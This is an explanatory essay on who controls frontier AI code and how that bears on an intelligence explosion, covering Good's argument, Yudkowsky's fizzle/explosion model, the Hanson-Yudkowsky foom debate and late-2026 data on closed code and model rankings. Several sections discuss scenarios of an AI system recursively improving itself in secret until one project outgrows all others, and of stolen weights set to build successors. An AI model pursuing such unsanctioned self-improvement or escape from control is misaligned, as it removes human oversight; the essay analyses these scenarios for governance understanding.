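# Proprietary AI code, small teams and the spread of advanced AI capabilities

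## What does it mean to control AI code, and what is an intelligence explosion?

AI code is the software that people use to build and run an AI model. It includes the programs that train the model, the pipelines that collect and clean its data, the simulated tasks it is trained on, the tools that test it and the programs that serve it to customers. A few companies write this software for the most capable models of the day (the "frontier") and keep much of it private. Controlling AI code means deciding who may read, copy, change or run it.

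That control would matter commercially in any industry, but it may matter much more in AI because of the "intelligence explosion", an idea the British statistician I. J. Good put forward in the 1960s. If machines become good at designing machines, each generation can help build the next, and progress may speed up sharply. Whether one company or many would take part depends partly on who has the code and how easily others can get it or manage without it.

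### What goes into a frontier model

The models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are very large collections of numbers, called weights. A training program adjusts the weights step by step until the model predicts text well. It then adjusts them further while the model attempts tasks and a checking program scores the attempts. The code for these programs is only one of the things needed to train a model.

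| Component | Free to copy? | Usual holder | What an outsider could do with it alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published ideas | Yes | Anyone who reads the papers | Write a training program and try it at small scale |
| Training programs and data pipelines | Yes | The company that wrote them | Study the company's methods, but train nothing large |
| Training data | Yes, though the files are huge and licences restrict some of them | The company and its suppliers; part is public | Little, until chips and a training program are at hand |
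| Training environments (simulated tasks with automatic scoring) | Yes | The company and its contractors | Test an existing model, or give it extra practice |
| Settings found by experiment (learning speed, mix of data, order of stages) | Yes; the main ones may fit on a page | The company | Very little, since they suit one particular training program |
| Tacit know-how (skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down) | No | Individual members of staff | Advise or join a team that has the rest |
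| Weights | Yes | The company; for open-weight models, anyone who downloads them | Run the model and adapt it |
| Compute (the computing power for training, testing and running models) | No | Cloud providers and the largest AI companies | Run open-weight models, or train a weaker model by public methods |

Suppose that three people each leave the same company with one item.

The first has only the weights, the finished product. A trillion weights at one byte each fill a terabyte, so they fit on a portable drive, and a single server with eight high-end chips has roughly enough memory to run them. This person can have the model working within days, run as many copies as they can afford servers for, and train it a little further for a particular task. They can also transfer some of its abilities to a smaller model by training that model on its answers, a technique called distillation. But the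 weights contain no readable account of the data, the stages of training or the experiments that failed, and this person will still have the old model when the company releases its next one.

Someone who has only the training code doesn't have a model they can run immediately. To train a comparable one, they would need the data the code was written to use and about as much compute as the company used, on chips similar enough that the code runs without months of adaptation. But the code also shows how the company works. Its configuration files often record settings that took many expensive experiments to find, and most of the code can be reused for the next model.

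The third person remembers one sentence. A real example, now public, is that for a fixed compute budget, a developer should increase the amount of training data in step with the size of the model. Algorithmic insights like this let developers get more capability from the same computing power, and many can be stated about as briefly. A student with a laptop can build almost nothing with such an insight, but a rival company that already has programs, data, staff and chips can test it in its next round of experiments and may end up with most of the benefit.

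The value of each component therefore depends on what the holder already has. The separation between product and recipe may not last. If a model is a capable AI researcher, someone with the stolen weights can set it to work writing a training program.

### Non-rival goods, and two ways to protect them

Economists call a good "non-rival" when one person's use of it does not reduce what is left for others. A chip is a rival good because it can't run one company's job while it is running another's. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) points out that software and knowledge about algorithms are non-rival, so more people can use them at very low extra cost. A leak, unlike the theft of a machine, therefore leaves the original owner with everything it had before except exclusivity.

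Bostrom notes that even a non-rival idea takes time and work to copy and implement, so its originator may have a period of effective monopoly even after telling everyone. Free software also helps only those with the hardware and skill to use it. And a firm can profit from an idea it gives away if it owns something that the idea makes more valuable. In Bostrom's example, a mining company invents a technique for reaching difficult ore. Competitors may copy the technique, but the company still has its own deposits. In AI, the nearest equivalent of the ore is probably compute.

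Openness comes in degrees. A company can publish a paper without the code, or weights without the data. According to Bostrom, even the most open laboratories of 2017 could have been more open, for instance by putting always-on webcams and microphones in the lab so that outsiders could listen to research conversations.

A company can use patents or trade secrets, the two main legal tools, to stop others from using its methods. A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for a limited term but requires disclosure, and the US patent office typically publishes an application within 18 months of filing. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It needs no registration and can last indefinitely, according to a legal guide on Mondaq. But whatever customers can see by using a product is typically not a trade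 secret, and the law acts only against people who obtain the information by improper means. A competitor who independently works out the same training method does not violate trade secret law, but could be liable if the method were patented.

AI methods are hard to patent. According to the Mondaq guide, many examiners and courts have treated AI innovations as abstract ideas, which are not patentable. A US appeals court also held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that an AI tool cannot be the inventor on a patent application, so inventions that come purely from an AI system probably cannot be patented. Copyright protects the text of a program but not functional matters such as model architecture and training methods. If AI systems come to do most of the research, secrecy could become the main legal protection for the results.

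### Good's argument

Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, published a version of the idea in *The Scientist Speculates* (1962). He imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then a far more expensive one at the level of a baby, then, for a small percentage more, "the baby Newton". People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected science to develop explosively at that stage. In present terms, teaching the machine how it was built means giving it the AI code.

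The famous statement of the intelligence explosion comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which most writers date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, a condition that quotations often omit. According to quotations collected on organism.earth, Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, which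 did not happen.

Even if a machine can design a better machine, the argument doesn't establish how much better the new one will be or how hard the next step will be. The philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise the "proportionality thesis": an increase in intelligence yields a proportional increase in the intelligence of the systems that the improved system can design. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) framed this as a question about returns on investment, namely how much additional ability to do intellectual work results when an AI system puts such work into improving AI.

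He explained the possible answers with a nuclear reactor, while warning that he intended no argument by analogy. In a pile of uranium each neutron leads, on average, to *k* new neutrons. If *k* is 0.9, then 100 neutrons become 90, then 81, and the reaction dies out. If *k* is 1.1, they become 110, then 121, and it grows. Yudkowsky set out three cases for AI:

- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** Gains get exponentially harder to find, so an amount of work *w* yields only log(*w*) of improvement. Reinvesting gives log(*w* + log(*w*)), and so on. With *w* = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first round gives 6.908, the second 6.915 and the third 6.915 again. The process has stopped.
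- **Combustion (*k* slightly above 1).** AI adds to a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries. Growth speeds up gradually, and no single system contributes more than a sliver of it.
- **Explosion (*k* well above 1, with a short cycle).** AI systems reinvest their gains in better algorithms and more hardware quickly enough that growth far outruns anything in human history.

The short cycle in the last case is easy to overlook. The first human-made reactor, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Output grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons were released after a delay. If the undelayed neutrons alone had produced a *k* of 1.0006, Yudkowsky notes, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

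Recent definitions of an intelligence explosion are based on speed and don't require a machine that surpasses every human at everything. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) brings together academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio with staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. In its summary of the paper, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, describes an explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. According to GovAI, only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more because AI systems can be copied and run in parallel. GovAI also cites Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic was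 measuring its own work, and the share of tasks completed by AI doesn't show how much faster research became, but the figure does suggest that the first part of Good's loop exists.

People often confuse the term "intelligence explosion" with two related ones. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process, and the "singularity" as the supposed end state.

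### The software-only version

AI progress has so far come from both more chips and better software. The supply of chips is slower to expand, because a new factory takes years to build. In a software intelligence explosion, better software alone accelerates AI progress, on a fixed stock of chips. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), this requires a feedback loop strong enough to keep progress accelerating with no growth in compute or in the number of human researchers. AI code matters most in this kind of intelligence explosion, because only code and methods improve.

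The same paper distinguishes two ways in which AI progress feeds back into research. "Efficiency" is the research output per unit of compute on tasks that AI can already do, and raising it is like adding more automated researchers. "Capability" is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Gains in efficiency alone eventually hit a limit. If AI can do eight weeks' worth of the work in a ten-week project, the other two weeks remain even if AI does its part instantly, so the project can go at most five times as fast. To go faster than that, AI has to take over the remaining tasks too. It is hard to say at present whether this feedback is strong enough to cause an intelligence explosion, partly because, according to the paper, researchers have no agreed measure of how far they have automated AI research.

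### Local and global

None of these definitions specifies how many would share in the process. Yudkowsky, who had argued about this with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008 and 2011, asked why the most advanced economy doesn't pull further and further ahead, if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. His answer was that knowledge crosses borders. At the time, China was growing by about 8% a year and Australia by about 3%, because China could cheaply import what others had already worked out. By contrast, the ancestors of humans left chimpanzees far behind, and none of their genetic improvements passed into the chimpanzee gene pool.

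In a **local** explosion, one project outgrows all the others. In Yudkowsky's extreme case, a few leading projects keep most of their research unpublished, and each project's code is so specific to its own system that the others couldn't easily use it anyway. One of them then finds a basic improvement in its algorithms that nobody else has. Even if that project runs millions of copies of its AI, the explosion is still local because they all work for one developer.

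In a **global** explosion, many projects and the wider economy advance together. AI systems are similar enough for developers to trade improvements in code, and a developer earns more by selling an innovation to many buyers than by keeping it. Those who fall behind catch up by acquiring knowledge cheaply, as China did. Yudkowsky expected humans to be largely left out even in a global explosion, since a better algorithm can't be installed in a brain. He also noted that the conditions in each of the two cases don't have to occur together. For instance, a world might have both secretive companies and interchangeable code.

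Most disputes about proprietary AI code concern how fast an intelligence explosion would go or how many groups would take part. The answers depend on each other. Imagine a company seven days ahead of its nearest rival. If capability, on some scale, doubles every year, the company is about 1.3% more capable than its rival. If it doubles every day, the company is 128 times as capable.

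## Why did Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about shared code?

Hanson and Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, began their debate in a long series of blog posts in late 2008 and continued it in 2011 before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of the 2011 event. "Foom" was their word for a sudden jump in an AI system's ability from weak to overwhelmingly strong.

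Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machines to take over most mental work. Hanson thought economic history gave some reason to watch for a jump, within the next century, to growth a hundred to a thousand times faster. At Jane Street he said the dispute was about how local the change would be when it started, not about how fast it might eventually go. He expected a global explosion and Yudkowsky expected a local one. How local it would be depended largely on whether AI developers could use one another's code, and on how much they would lose by working alone.

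### A small team in a basement

Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe his scenario. In this scenario, a small team of AI programmers, much like the hopeful teams of 2011, finds a few deep insights and combines them with what other scientists have published. It then works in private until it has a system that can reprogram itself. The system improves its own code, uses each improvement to find the next, and reads the internet to learn what people already know.

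In a December 2008 post, Yudkowsky argued that one AI project's improvements would not spread to others because AI systems could not easily share what they had learned. At the time, someone writing a chess program could get a database of stored games, but nobody sold learned knowledge that would plug into a new system. He thought this would be hard to change. If two AI systems running the same source code each saw an apple for the first time, each would form its own concept of the apple and build further ideas on it. From then on, their thoughts would in effect be written in different languages. The problem would be worse for two systems with different designs.

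Yudkowsky thought the same barrier applied to code, because an improvement to the inside of one program is of little use to a program organised in another way. He granted that a general algorithm for some common subtask might be worth selling, but said that only a few algorithms had ever caught on widely. He also argued that AI systems able to understand and adapt one another's algorithms would already be able to do AI theory, and he expected the intelligence explosion to have begun before many such systems existed.

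By 2011, Yudkowsky was comparing AI projects to species, whose members exchange genes only with each other. The projects tended to write their own code and took little from each other beyond some published libraries. A project that used only published work and its own code would not suffer the way a country would if it cut itself off from world trade.

### Why Hanson bet on the sharers

Hanson's first example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart saw early that computer tools could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that pursued this plan for years. If a head start in self-improving tools could ever let a small group outgrow everyone else, his team should have had a chance. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that a few more insights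 would have helped, even if Engelbart could have seen modern software. Useful tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak because better tools did not give the team better brains. This is a fair answer to the example, but it leaves open how strong the loop would be in an AI system.

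In "Shared AI Wins", Hanson answered the point about incompatible designs by arguing that almost every new technology starts in a wide variety of forms and then converges on one that later seems obvious. For example, there were once steam-powered cars, and tubes that carried mail by air pressure. Researchers who want to publish papers have little reason to make their systems compatible, but companies that sell software have more reason to. As standards settle, developers compete on smaller variations, and those who keep to odd standards become marginal. Hanson therefore saw the diversity of AI designs in 2008 as a sign that the field was young. He expected loners who started from scratch to lose to groups that shared enough standards to pool their improvements.

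At Jane Street, Hanson made the same point about programming languages, saying that a language with many users improves faster because more people can help improve it. Yudkowsky remarked that their hosts seemed to use a language of their own. An audience member said that it was merely esoteric. Hanson described a trade-off in which a private tool can fit its owner's needs exactly but has fewer people working on it.

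The two also disagreed about secrecy. Hanson said that a country in a total war would be wise to keep a directly useful military technology to itself, but that in most other cases people gain more by sharing technology. A software company that moves to Silicon Valley accepts that its secrets will leak as staff come and go, and in return benefits from its neighbours' leaks. Yudkowsky called such leakage a lesser form of publication. He saw published research and proprietary research, but knew of no group of firms that traded innovations only with each other.

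Yudkowsky then told the audience that his own institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that everyone else would publish. People laughed, but the remark points to a real gap in Hanson's argument. Hanson compared a team that shares with an isolated one, but a team can also read everything others publish while keeping its own work secret. His answer about leaks covers only knowledge that people pick up by mixing with others, at conferences or through hiring. It gives a company less reason to publish, because the company can use other people's papers and free software without contributing anything.

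### Humans, farming and industry

In 2008 Hanson listed about fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. For example, leaks and shared standards narrow the gap, while it widens when there are legal barriers to sharing or when a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added how differently the competitors are designed and how quickly each one's output feeds back into its own improvement. So they largely agreed about what produces a runaway winner, but disagreed about how those factors would apply to AI.

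Hanson supported his view with three turning points after which, he said, the world economy grew a hundred or more times faster:

- **The arrival of humans.** Other species could not copy what made humans special, or trade with them. Humans displaced their rivals.
- **Farming.** The first farmers took over some territory, but their neighbours also copied them and interbred with them. Hanson put the split at about fifty–fifty.
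- **Industry.** Edinburgh, which he named as an early centre, gained some advantage without taking over the world. Northern Europe came closer to doing so, but its regions needed each other and a larger economy around them, and others could copy what they did.

The first movers' advantage shrank as copying and trade became easier. Hanson thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily, partly due to shared standards, and he saw it as a good sign for the future.

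Three cases are not many, and Hanson himself said that nobody is sure what caused them. Yudkowsky objected that AI belongs with the first case. Chimpanzees share about 95% of human DNA and have almost the same brain areas. They also have skills that humans lack, such as fishing for ants with a branch. But there is no branch of science in which they outperform humans because they know more about the subject. Yudkowsky thought this showed how much a small difference in architecture can matter. Hanson drew nearly the opposite lesson. He said humans had gained the ability to pass on what they learned, which allowed culture to accumulate. On this account, humans gained their very large advantage over other species by sharing what they learned.

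A lagging AI project is more like a country next to an industrial power if its staff can understand and use what the leader produces, and more like a chimpanzee if they can't. At present they probably can, because rival companies hire from the same universities and run similar programs on similar chips. The comparison with chimpanzees would fit better if the leader's AI systems began to write code that no outsider could follow.

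### What each argument depends on

Hanson divided a mind, or any complex system, into "architecture" and "content". Architecture is its most important and least modular features, and content is everything in small, separable pieces. In these terms, Yudkowsky's argument runs:

1. Intelligence depends mostly on architecture, and architecture depends on a small number of deep insights. (In 2011 he guessed that about ten were still missing.)
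2. A small team can find the missing insights, starting from what others have published.
3. A system with the right architecture can improve its own code and quickly absorb existing human knowledge.
4. Other projects can't easily use its improvements, and human brains can't use them at all.
5. Therefore the first project to build such a system outgrows everyone else.

Hanson's argument runs:

1. Intelligence depends mostly on a large stock of content, which accumulates piece by piece.
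2. The pieces accumulate faster in a large group that exchanges them than in a project that works alone.
3. Commercial developers will settle on common standards, which make the pieces easier to exchange and to copy.
4. Therefore AI as a whole may improve very quickly, but no one project gets far ahead of the others.

Each argument depends mostly on its first premise. If only ten insights are missing, a small team might find them and then need little from anyone else, but if a million small pieces are missing, a small team couldn't produce them alone. Hanson used cities to explain the difference. Someone could lay out a new city in the desert with much better roads and pipes than New York's, but few people would move there, because most of New York's value comes from its people and the many specific things they do.

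Hanson also put numbers on his doubt. Suppose a system found twenty deep insights, each of which doubled its effectiveness and so helped it find the next. Together they would multiply its effectiveness by 2^20, or about a million. He thought this was far too little to take over the world, because the system would start below the level of one person and would need roughly the capacity of everyone in the world, about ten billion times that of one person. A factor of ten billion takes about 33 doublings. With only ten insights, each would have to make the system ten times as effective.

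Yudkowsky thought that the insights only had to bring the system to the point where it could improve itself, not supply the whole factor, and that the hardware would help. He put the brain's speed at about 200 cycles per second and a laptop's at two billion. A machine that did what a brain does a million times faster would get through a year of thinking in about 31 seconds. But, as Hanson answered, the rivals would have the same laptops, and a local explosion requires one team to have something that the others lack.

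Yudkowsky's argument needs either a very quick intelligence explosion or a team that can keep a secret, because a departing employee can easily take a short, powerful idea along. In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that even an explosion lasting two years would be enough for his argument. Hanson replied that if others could see the system after one year, they might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that maintaining security for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of". Hanson's large stock of content would be harder for an employee to take, since nobody could memorize all of it, but it is also hard to build alone.

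Hanson could imagine one group leaping ahead through whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running a model of it on a computer. An emulation that is almost right is useless, but once the last error is fixed, it has everything the person knows. If computers were already cheap by then, the first team to succeed could run many copies. Hanson thought this order of events relatively unlikely, but it was an example of what he was asking for, a specific threshold at which a small lead suddenly becomes a large one. Yudkowsky believed that AI had such a threshold too, and compared it to his phone number, where dialling 90% of the digits correctly doesn't get you 90% of him.

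### Could a small team beat a large organisation?

An audience member in 2011 asked whether a government might develop AI in secret. Yudkowsky said he was not very afraid of that. He thought the problem needed good methods and a few well-chosen researchers with the freedom to explore, and that large numbers of people or computers would not solve it. In his 2013 paper on the returns from investing in AI, he added that human science scales "ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists, and that an extra decade seems worth far more than extra staff.

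*Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, a 2013 blog post, argues that Yudkowsky underrated organisations such as Google and the US Department of Defense. According to the post, doubling the number of researchers rarely halves the time to a solution, but the returns are probably not as bad as Yudkowsky claimed. Perhaps science needs more people each decade because the remaining problems are harder. The post also argues that people tend to credit individuals with what groups have done. Einstein supplied some of the physics behind the atom bomb, but building one took the Manhattan Project and more than 100,000 people. Nobel Prizes are increasingly shared, and single-author papers have become rare.

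This evidence is indirect. Long author lists partly reflect how universities assign credit, as conceded in the post. An engineering project that starts from known physics may also be a poor guide to a problem that nobody yet understands.

The best reply came from a commenter under the post who sympathised with Yudkowsky's institute but conceded that the easiest path might be to apply huge amounts of staff and computing power until a clumsy system happened to start improving itself. The commenter noted that evolution had produced intelligence without any insight, and thought that Google, China, the US National Security Agency or the bank Goldman Sachs might well manage it with the computers available 35 years later. But the commenter argued that a small group could still hope to get there first, because outstanding philosophical skill is rare and large organisations don't select for it.

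The concession has been a more accurate forecast than the hope. Large, well-funded companies used a lot of compute to build today's most capable models, much sooner than the commenter had imagined.

### How the predictions turned out

No intelligence explosion of either kind has happened, so events since 2011 can test the premises but not the conclusions.

Yudkowsky did worst on compute. In 2008 he guessed that a desktop computer from that year, or perhaps even from 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's with the right program. Hanson wrote after the Jane Street debate that successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough for people to apply old methods more vigorously. That is a good description of AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the present boom in 2012. Neural networks were decades old by then, but AlexNet's developers used graphics chips to train a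 much larger one than they otherwise could have. Developers have increased their compute enormously since then. Yudkowsky has attributed this to the researchers' limits and suggested that better ones would have needed far less. He may be right, but nobody has demonstrated it, and a team in a basement can't afford to train a frontier model.

Hanson was also right that designs would converge, and AI projects have turned out to be much less like separate species than Yudkowsky thought. Most leading language models are now variants of one architecture, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Developers at rival companies use many of the same free software libraries, such as PyTorch. An improvement to the transformer can help with speech and images as well as text, and people at other companies can usually understand it and try it.

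But frontier companies still write their own training programs and data pipelines and keep much of this code private. His remark that research is either published or proprietary still describes the industry fairly well. Hanson's standards have made improvements easy to copy once they are known, but they don't require anyone to reveal them.

The apple example has partly held up too. Developers can sometimes merge two models by averaging their weights, but this generally works only if both models started from the same weights. Models trained separately from the start don't have interchangeable parts. Knowledge can still pass between them through distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, because those answers are ordinary text.

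Both men can claim some support on content. Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts into a database by hand, and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky thought Cyc nearly worthless, and today's leading models do without it. In "Shared AI Wins", Hanson also called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence, an idea that language models have made look much more reasonable. Still, their data consists largely of what people have written, so Hanson was right to insist that an AI system would have to inherit large parts of human knowledge, though he was wrong about how it would acquire them.

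Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind presented in 2017, as support for his view. It became superhuman at the board game Go without studying any human games, so it did not need centuries of human expertise. Hanson replied that this was weak evidence, because he had always allowed that narrow tools might improve quickly without much content. I give more weight to language models, which can do far more kinds of tasks and learn from enormous amounts of human text.

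Yudkowsky has also pointed to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as a simple design that generalised more widely than Hanson's view allowed. In his 2008 posts, Yudkowsky predicted that a system able to replace a human in biology research would also be able to learn many other jobs. It is harder to find a clear prediction in those posts that a simple design would be enough.

Hanson had not changed his mind by September 2019, when the research group AI Impacts interviewed him. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that innovation consists mostly of many small things, with a few bigger ones. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives, for instance, rose fairly smoothly from about 1800 on. He accepted that AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, was a larger step than usual, but considered it in line with the previous 70 years of computing. He thought many people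 still overestimated the chance of a foom, although more seemed to have moved away from the idea. He said his view could change if he saw evidence that single innovations had made a big difference to a system's performance, or that the brains of humans and other primates have important differences in architecture.

Hanson argued in the interview that citations follow the same pattern in every academic field, with the few most-cited papers receiving a fairly small share of the total. This is weak support for his view that innovation consists of many small steps, because citations measure how much attention an idea gets, not how much it adds to a system's performance. He also put AI at least a century away, which now looks much too long, given that AI systems already do some of the research at the companies that build them. His view of innovation could still be right, because many small steps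 can add up to very fast progress.

Large AI companies now lead the field, and neither man described that kind of organisation. They fall between the two cases Hanson compared, a lone team and a whole world of developers who share code. Their researchers share code freely with one another and very little with outsiders, but read whatever their rivals publish. Small improvements can accumulate inside such a company as Hanson described, while staying private. If most of the company's advantage comes from these improvements, one leaked idea will not help a rival much, because the rival will have to build up a comparable stock of its own. But a single departing employee might be enough to close the gap if most of the advantage comes from a few insights.

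## How concentrated is the leading code today?

Whether a single leak could erase a company's lead depends partly on how many companies hold leading code and how many people inside them have access to it. In late 2026, three companies have the strongest models, and all three keep their weights and training code private. It is much harder to find out how many people can read the code, because AI companies rarely publish that number or the size of their core research teams.

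### How many companies are at the frontier

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into a single index score. When it rebuilt the index in late October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, but Google caught up within weeks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) gives the new leader, Claude Fable 5.2, a score of 65. According to Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra then took second place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The table lists these three companies and three Chinese developers, whose scores date from October.

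| Developer | Model | Score | Can anyone download the weights? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | No |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | No |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | No |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | Not yet in October |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | 32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | 32 | Yes |

The field looks more crowded when ordinary users judge it. On the website Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. According to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese summary of the rankings for late November, Google had the top three models and Meta's Muse Wonder was level with the third. Anthropic had the next six, and OpenAI had none in the top ten. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was 22nd, but only 39 points behind the leader. If the scores work like chess ratings, voters would prefer the leader to Kimi K3 only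 about 56% of the time. But votes on everyday questions are a poor guide to how well a model does difficult research, so the index probably matters more here.

Three companies are therefore clearly at the frontier, and Meta may be a fourth. Behind them are several Chinese developers, including Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and how close they are depends on the test. In September, Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the leader on the index. After the October revision, the gap was 12 points if Kimi K3.1 Pro is counted as open, and 26 points if only downloadable models are counted. The new version relies more on private questions and on science. Some models may have done well on the old tests because they had seen similar questions in training, or the new tests may cover what these models do badly.

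Companies can also change their policy on releasing weights. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight new models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, and customers can use all eight only through the companies' servers. One of them is Qwen4-Max from Alibaba, which became well known among developers for its open-weight models.

### From open publishing to closed reports

In the mid-2010s, AI companies competed for researchers partly by letting them publish. Google released TensorFlow, its machine-learning library, as free software in November 2015. A month later, OpenAI announced its founding and said it would encourage its researchers to publish papers and code. Even Apple, which had been unusually secretive, said in December 2016 that its AI researchers could publish. When Google researchers presented the transformer in 2017, they put code for it online. In 2018, Google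 gave away the code and weights of BERT, a language model that it later used in its search engine.

OpenAI said in its charter of April 2018 that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because of possible misuse, but released the weights nine months later. The GPT-3 paper of 2020 still gave the model's size and the mix of training data, but outsiders could use the model only through OpenAI's servers. The GPT-4 technical report of March 2023 was about a hundred pages long but did not give the model's size, the hardware, the training compute, the data or the training method. OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for leaving these out. It is hard to tell how much each reason mattered, since both led to the same decision.

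Google also became more secretive. The Washington Post reported that Google's head of AI told staff in February 2023 to hold back papers until the work had gone into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI.

*Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, provides the most direct measure of how access to AI code has changed. Of 95 notable models from 2025, 80 were released without their training code and only four had open-source training code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. The chapter uses a list that the research organisation Epoch AI selects by hand, so it does not cover every model, and a company that releases many models counts many times. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba account for 42 of the 95. Universities produced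 only one notable model without an industry partner. The number of AI papers kept growing over the same years, so a count of papers would not show the shift away from releasing code.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers more kinds of information. It scores each company on its disclosure of 100 items about how it builds a model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025.

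Scores fell partly because the researchers changed the list of items in 2025, required more useful disclosures and added companies, two of which tied for the lowest score. According to Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, much of the earlier rise occurred because companies could submit reports in 2024 containing information they had never published. In 2025, only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%.

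Comparisons between companies are more informative because the same changes applied to all of them. Meta lost 29 points between 2024 and 2025 and OpenAI lost 14, while Google lost six and Anthropic five. Of the six companies with scores in all three years, Meta and OpenAI were the top two in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025. Some individual disclosures also stopped. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, although its score remained fairly high.

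The three most open companies in 2025 were IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, with IBM scoring 95. All three sell mainly to businesses, which may want to know what they are buying. None has a model near the top of the capability rankings, so they probably have less to lose by explaining their methods.

### How many researchers matter?

*When AI starts writing itself*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, quotes an estimate from Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions at the non-profit Forethought Research. He said there might be only "double digits" of top researchers, or 10 to 99 people, driving the biggest innovations in AI today. He contrasted them with the thousands or millions of AI researchers that a company could run as copies of one model. The article gives no list of names, survey or calculation behind the number, so it is best treated as an informed guess.

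Some indirect evidence fits the guess. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, had eight authors. Transformer also mentions reports that Meta offered signing bonuses of $100 million to lure researchers from rivals, which would make little sense if most researchers were interchangeable. But a company might pay that much for a researcher's knowledge of a rival's methods as well as for talent.

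Building a model takes many more people than inventing the main idea. The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, the GPT-4 report credited several hundred people, and the first paper on Google's Gemini models listed more than a thousand. Some of the people listed did only a small part of the work, but the lists are compatible with both Davidson's estimate and GovAI's figure of thousands of people in frontier AI research. A few dozen people might supply the most important ideas while thousands test them and make them work.

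Davidson's number could be right without implying that a team of 50 could replace the field, because it may be possible to identify the 50 people only in hindsight. Suppose that 1,000 researchers each pursue a risky idea and 50 of the ideas turn out to be important. Those 50 researchers would have driven the biggest innovations, but nobody could have named them in advance. A company that had hired only 50 of the 1,000 would probably have ended up with two or three of the important ideas.

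### Who can see the code?

A Reuters story of November 2026, carried by The Indian Express, describes much wider access at OpenAI. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that OpenAI had stored most of its code in a single repository, or "monorepo". Anyone at OpenAI with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a site for storing code, and in the messaging program Slack.

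OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo does not contain all of its code, the weights or other critical details of its models. One of the five people also said OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive work.

The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because the first describes how OpenAI stored most of its code and the second describes the most sensitive part. How much a rival could learn from the monorepo alone remains in dispute, and outsiders can't check it. The story also doesn't give the number of people with access.

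Software companies often keep their code in a single repository, so that engineers can reuse each other's work and fix a fault everywhere at once. Google engineers wrote in 2016 that about 95% of the company's developers shared one, with tighter limits on some files, such as those containing business-critical algorithms. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI and Anthropic have also tried to keep their internal research culture fairly open, because it attracts staff and helps them come up with new ideas. Each restriction on who may read the code protects it a little better but makes it a little harder for colleagues to build on.

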